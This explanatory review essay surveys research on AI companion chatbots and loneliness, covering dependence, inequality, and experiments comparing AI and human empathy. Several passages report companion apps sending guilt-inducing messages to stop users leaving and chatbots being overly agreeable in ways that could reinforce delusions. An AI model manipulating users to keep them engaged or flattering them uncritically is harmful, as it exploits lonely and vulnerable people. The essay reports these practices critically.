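Users who depended on AI emotionally were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence by asking people to rate four statements from 1 to 5, such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". Each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had equally strong human ties. A two-point difference in dependence would therefore correspond to a 1.5-point difference in loneliness, which is more than the average gap between users and non-users. Dependence may make people lonelier, or very lonely people may find it harder to stop using the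 chatbot.

### Do companions widen the gap between the connected and the isolated?

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Singapore-based researchers Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that chatbots could increase inequality in social life. Chatbots would reduce that inequality if isolated people gained the most from them.

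SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) argues that people with close family and friends use companion chatbots as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, and end up with better relationships. People who are isolated, or who can't get mental health care, are more likely to use them as a substitute for people. In its account, this gives them less practice in dealing with others, so their social skills decline, human company becomes harder to find and less rewarding, and their relationships get worse.

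The researchers add that harm becomes likely when several layers of protection fail at once, and they consider regulation the weakest layer. Many countries treat companion chatbots as ordinary consumer apps. The researchers recommend age-appropriate design, limits on emotionally manipulative features, mandatory procedures for users in crisis, and support for human contact.

The paper organises existing research into a framework and reports no new trial, so each step is only as well supported as the studies behind it. Some evidence supports the claim that isolated people use chatbots differently, since Character.AI users with fewer confidants were more likely to come mainly for companionship. It is less clear that isolated people are replacing others with chatbots. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* described their chatbot as filling gaps that people left, though someone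 whose friendships are fading might say the same.

The decline in social skills is the least certain step. To show it, researchers would have to test isolated people's skills repeatedly and find a faster decline among those with a chatbot. The closest evidence is Hu's survey of Chinese students, in which those who felt supported by chatbots later reported more social anxiety, but anxiety is not a loss of skill.

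The studies' findings also differ on who benefits. Hu found that feeling supported by a chatbot was linked to less loneliness mainly among students who had plenty of human support, as expected from the Singapore argument. In the Guangzhou study, the link was strongest among people with few ties. Age, what the researchers measured, or the lack of random assignment in both studies might explain the difference. A large randomized trial that reported results separately for isolated and well-connected people would be much better evidence than either study.

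Similar fears about the internet turned out to be partly right. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut's team at Carnegie Mellon found in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up with the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. But in a second, larger sample, people who were outgoing or had more social support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with less support did worse. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model, a phrase the Singapore researchers also use. The comparison is limited because a lonely person could meet other people online in 1998, which a companion chatbot doesn't make possible.

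### The case for access

The gap in loneliness between well-connected and isolated people can widen even when a companion helps both groups. Suppose it reduces loneliness by 0.4 points in well-connected people and 0.1 points in isolated people. The gap grows by 0.3 points, but taking the companion away would make both groups lonelier. The wider gap is a reason to improve the companion for isolated people, or to give them something better as well. It is a reason to keep companions from them only if companions make them lonelier or harm them in some other way.

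Some users report large benefits. SmarterArticles also describes a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% were lonely, and 30 said without being asked that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and people who felt worse may have left the app before the survey. Still, a policy that cut off lonely users for their own protection would have to account for students like these 30.

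The case against relying on companions is strongest for the same group. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that substituting chatbots for people is especially worrying when disability, stigma, remoteness or irregular working hours keep users from company. Such people have little else to fall back on if an app changes or shuts down, and few friends who would notice if it began to harm them. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) also warn that companies can exploit loneliness for profit. According to an article from Harvard, De Freitas has found that when users try to log off, some companions send messages designed to keep them from leaving. The article also warns that a chatbot that agrees with everything could reinforce delusions in people with dementia, a group that Satake and colleagues' review left out.

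These concerns limit the "better than nothing" argument without defeating it. It is most convincing over a single evening, when the woman who can't leave her home loses little by talking to Replika if nobody was going to call. Over a year, the chatbot may affect whether she looks for other company and whether anyone thinks she needs it, so "nothing" may no longer be the right comparison.

Whether people have anyone to talk to also depends partly on what others choose to provide. Bergsträsser and colleagues describe a programme in which nursing students wrote letters to older members of religious communities, who became less lonely. The evidence for such schemes has many of the same weaknesses as the evidence for robots, but a letter can reach someone who is housebound. A council considering buying chatbots for housebound residents should compare them with the letters, calls and visits it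 could arrange for the same money.

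## Why a conversation with a person does more

If the chatbot Sam really wrote more empathetic messages than the students in British Columbia, something other than the wording must explain the students' advantage. People may respond differently when they know they are talking to a person, or when they get the partner they wanted. They may value attention more if giving it took time or effort, or they may need someone they can help in return. Researchers have tested some of these ideas in randomized experiments, but they mostly measured how people felt right after a message or a chat, not how lonely they were weeks later.

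### The same words with a different label

De Freitas's experiment with a disguised chatbot couldn't show how believing that a partner is human affects people, because most participants realized it was a chatbot. A better method is to vary what people are told about a reply separately from who wrote it. An early example is *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), in which people described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

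*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought a person had written their reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who thought an AI had. Who they thought had written it mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" means little if the writer has no feelings. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI rated the reply lower.

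The most detailed numbers come from a German study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). Students took turns with a partner in answering personal questions, for instance about their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had all been written in advance, some by other students and the rest by Google's PaLM 2 model in the role of invented students. Random pauses of a few seconds made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness.

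These are the average scores for closeness. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages:

| Who wrote the answers | Participants expected a person | Participants expected an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

When participants expected a person, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students. Kleinert and colleagues think this is because the AI's answers contained more self-disclosure. But the memories in those answers were made up, so a chatbot that is honest about being a chatbot couldn't offer them.

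Overall, participants who expected an AI felt 0.45 points less close, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote less, 182 words on average compared with 198, which the researchers take as a sign of lower motivation. This can explain only part of the gap. The difference in length is about 0.25 standard deviations, and length had a correlation of 0.26 with closeness, so even if writing more makes people feel closer, it accounts for

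0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

or roughly a quarter of the effect.

Much of the gap existed before the personal questions began. Closeness rose by 1.21 points among participants who expected a person and by 1.03 among those who expected an AI. This difference accounts for 0.18 points of the gap, and the other 0.27 already existed when participants knew little more than their partner's name, age and subject. The label seems to matter largely because of what people expect of an AI, and the conversation still brought participants closer to a partner they thought was artificial.

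People also don't always favor the reply they know a person wrote. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to somebody else's experiences. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written which. But judging sympathy for a stranger is easier than being comforted by it, so we learn less about lonely people from this study than from the other experiments.

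The students knew Sam was an AI, yet they felt as close to Sam as others did to their human partners. They did not become less lonely, however. This suggests that the label was not the main reason Sam did worse, since we would expect it to have made the students feel less close to Sam. Perhaps the label affects loneliness in some other way, for example because having a friend who is a person changes how someone sees their own social life.

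Researchers could test this by having students text with human partners for two weeks and telling half of them that the partner is an AI. If that half stayed lonelier, believing that the partner is human would explain more of the benefit. But it would be hard to justify deceiving lonely students for so long, and partners would soon reveal that they were human, for example by complaining about a lecture both students had attended.

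### Getting the partner one asked for

In everyday life, people usually decide for themselves whom to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) reports four studies of this decision.

In the first study, 229 people recalled an important emotional experience from the past month and chose whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. Three quarters chose the AI. Across the first three studies, people who chose the AI expected about as much emotional support from it as from a person, but much less judgment. Those who chose a person expected far more support from a person than from the AI, and no more judgment.

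The second and third studies added a real conversation. After people had made their choice, the researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant, regardless of that choice, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. The researchers told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

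Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated their partner's empathy 0.7 points higher and their own satisfaction 1.2 points higher than those who got a person. Among people who had asked for a person, the AI's only clear advantage was a smaller one in satisfaction, about 0.5 points. An automatic rater scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for an AI, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

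In these experiments, people who wanted to talk to a person were at least as satisfied with the AI, though the title might suggest otherwise. The results therefore don't explain a human advantage, but they limit the claim that AI gives better support, since that held mainly for people who had wanted an AI.

It is also unclear whether getting the partner one prefers matters in itself. The researchers randomized people's partners but not their preferences, and people who ask for an AI may simply like talking to AIs. The students in British Columbia did not choose their partner, and Sam might have been more help to those who wanted a chatbot, but nobody has tested that over two weeks.

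### What people choose next time

After their five-minute conversations, participants said whom they would choose for a future emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70% chose an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI makes people more likely to choose it again.

The published group sizes suggest a slightly different interpretation. Before the conversation, 358 of the 529 people who went on to talk to an AI (68%) had asked for one, as had 258 of the 415 who went on to talk to a person (62%). Afterwards, preference for AI was about 2 percentage points higher in the first group, and preference for a person was about 17 points higher in the second. Most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people who tried talking to a stranger and became more willing to do it again.

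This comparison is rough, because the second question asked about a "human stranger" and an unspecified future event, and no group went without a conversation. But the wording was the same for everyone, so it can't explain why the groups' answers changed so differently.

The fourth study shows a clearer shift towards AI. It uses the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people different topics to discuss with ChatGPT. Before and after the month, they said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a person:

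| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Free choice | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Non-personal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

The topics were assigned at random, so talking about personal matters probably caused the shift towards AI. People who received more validation of their feelings from ChatGPT also moved further towards AI, but validation wasn't assigned at random, and people who shared more problems naturally received more of it.

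After a month of personal conversations, seven in ten people still said they would choose a person. The abstract describes people's choices as "progressively redirecting away from human connection", which goes further than the data, because the researchers only asked about preferences, once before and once after, and did not record whom people turned to. Someone who now likes the idea of asking ChatGPT about a quarrel may still call her sister instead.

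### Attention that costs something

A person can give their full attention to only a few others, so receiving it suggests that one matters to them, whereas a chatbot will answer anyone. Osmonbekov quotes Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, who says that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people "that sense of being known by another person". Epley was commenting on the French trial, which had no human partners and so can't show how much being known would have helped.

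In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested the related idea that people value empathy partly for the effort behind it. Participants imagined distressing situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. In the last of four studies, 148 people described their own experiences and received replies some hours later.

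In every study, people chose the human more often (57% to 62% of the time) but rated the AI's replies higher. They rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came from times when people were willing to hear from an AI.

The results on effort are mixed. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort, on a five-point scale, was associated with feeling 1.09 points more heard by a person but only 0.72 points more heard by an AI. Effort thus seemed to matter more when it came from a person, as the theory predicts. But participants rated the AI's effort 0.78 points higher than the humans'. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as though the AI were a person.

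People may also assume that a reply they like took effort. To test whether effort itself matters, researchers could send everyone the same reply and tell each person, at random, that its author had spent either one minute or twenty on it. If the stated time made no difference, that would be evidence against the theory.

The AI's lead in making people feel heard shrank when the human replies were better. Student research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. For the third, the researchers used replies that others had selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders, and the AI's lead fell from 0.84 points to 0.21. The average stranger may be a poor listener in writing, but the AI did only slightly better than good listeners.

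A friend's attention might also matter because the friend has chosen to give it. This might explain what happened later between the British Columbia pairs, though not how they began, since the researchers matched the students at random and reminded them to write. The students had to send only one message a day, so a partner who sent ten, or suggested swapping phone numbers, was choosing to spend time with the other student. Sam always replied, so its replies weren't evidence that it liked anyone. Researchers could test this by telling some students that their partner had picked them from several profiles, and others that a computer had made the match.

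### Having someone to help

People may also need to give support, because being useful to someone makes them feel that they matter. Sam had no troubles of its own, so students had little chance to support it, and they showed it less empathy than other students showed a fellow student.

This explanation is still conjecture. No experiment seems to have randomly varied how much support lonely people give and then compared chatbots with human partners. The explanation would be wrong if loneliness fell as much among students who only received support as among those who also gave it. An easy first step would be to build on the experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which over 500 participants served as listeners but the analysis covered only the people who shared. Measuring listeners' loneliness before and after the conversation would show whether it changes when they help a stranger for five minutes.

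Practical questions can have the same effect. When people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI and asked others for help instead, the helpers may have benefited too.

One objection is that a chatbot can appear to need something. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion apps appeal to both the wish to be comforted and the wish to comfort someone else. Some apps send messages to keep users from leaving, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who feels guilty and stays is, in a sense, looking after the chatbot.

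Feeling needed by a chatbot might relieve loneliness, as it reportedly did for older adults in Singapore who helped an AI companion. If a controlled trial confirmed this, it would be evidence against the idea that only a person can meet the need to be useful. But De Freitas fears that people who care for a companion will care less for other people. He predicts that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will be the ones who withdraw from people, which is also untested.

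He also argues that these bonds are real attachments, comparable to those between people. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. However, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that bonds with chatbots and robots can be personally meaningful, but that there isn't enough evidence to show they are true attachments.

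### Nobody to judge you

Chatbots are easy to talk to partly because they rarely disagree. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, which can make them too agreeable because people tend to like support and politeness. Valeria Pfeifer, who studies how much people speak, told the Association for Psychological Science that a face-to-face conversation always carries the risk of saying something the other person dislikes. An agreeable chatbot removes much of that risk.

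There is good evidence that this makes talking easier. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine working in a bookshop and arriving late because of a traffic jam. The participants heard a recording of a rude supervisor and wrote about how it made them feel. They then all heard the same supportive message, which half believed came from a colleague and half from an AI.

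Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 compared with 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5) and less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). A second experiment with 1,099 people had similar results when the human was a stranger on a support hotline. Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. But a third study, in 2023, used live conversations about people's own bad experiences and also found less fear of judgment with an AI.

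The AI label comforted people here, but in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues it made the same words less comforting. The two results may have a common cause. When Raveendhran and Foulk asked people about their general expectations, people said an AI was much less likely than a person to judge them, but also much less capable of empathy. Someone who is ashamed of having shouted at her children may want a listener who won't think badly of her. If she mainly wants to know that somebody cares, an AI's sympathy is worth less to her because she believes it is less capable of empathy.

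Some argue that acceptance means more from someone who could have rejected you, but it is harder to say whether the lack of risk makes conversations with a chatbot less valuable in the long run. Another possibility is that talking to people corrects a fear of being judged. In a study by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to a stranger found strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.2 points. Even a kind chatbot can't correct someone's fear of people, and that fear may be what keeps her at home.

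This would help to explain why the benefit of texting a fellow student lasted longer than a single conversation, but nobody has shown that it was a reason in British Columbia. A fairly direct test would give lonely people either an agreeable chatbot or one that sometimes disagrees, and measure their loneliness after several weeks. If the two groups fared equally, agreeableness would probably not be the problem.

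Agreeable chatbots don't necessarily make people think less of real conversations. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in the experiment where people used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation, the chatbot was often too positive, but this did not affect how participants rated the real conversation, even when it went differently.

Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips. Someone who is starving should eat them if there is nothing else, she told the association, but they shouldn't replace "better forms of social nourishment". The comparison fits the evidence that relief comes quickly and fades. It also implies that chatbots can reduce people's desire for human company, and the shift in preferences after a month of personal chats is weak evidence of this. It is less clear that chatbots help severely lonely people, since Dunn says nobody yet knows whether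 they do.

### Would a better chatbot close the gap?

Making chatbots more eloquent probably won't be enough to make them help with loneliness as much as people do. People already felt closer to characters from PaLM 2, a model now long out of date, than to real students when they thought both were people. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern of results with GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. If the wording is already good enough, improving it won't address the other possible causes of the difference.

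A chatbot with memory could help its users feel known, because it can ask on Friday how Thursday's exam went. De Freitas wonders whether Sam, the chatbot in British Columbia, lacked memory between sessions, but it had some, so a complete lack of memory can't explain its results. A richer memory might still help more. It would also give users more to lose, since companies can change a companion overnight. When Replika removed a feature for erotic roleplay, many users expressed sadness on Reddit and a sense of having lost someone.

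Voice is a less promising explanation for the gap, because Sam and the students both typed. Pfeifer told Osmonbekov that connections formed through typing are weaker than those formed face to face, but that would have affected the human partners equally. A chatbot with a warm voice may well be better company than one that only writes, but the fair comparison would then be with a phone call to a person.

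Attitudes may matter more, since much of the AI label's effect seems to come from what people expect. Those expectations can change quickly. After five minutes with an AI, people thought it considerably more supportive than before, including those who had asked for a person. The label may lose some of its effect as more people have such conversations.

So far, however, there is little sign that people are steadily becoming more open to talking to an AI. In the two experiments by Shi and colleagues that recruited people in the same way, the share who asked for an AI fell from 69.6% in autumn 2025 to 63.2% in spring 2026. With 842 and 823 people, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to changing attitudes.
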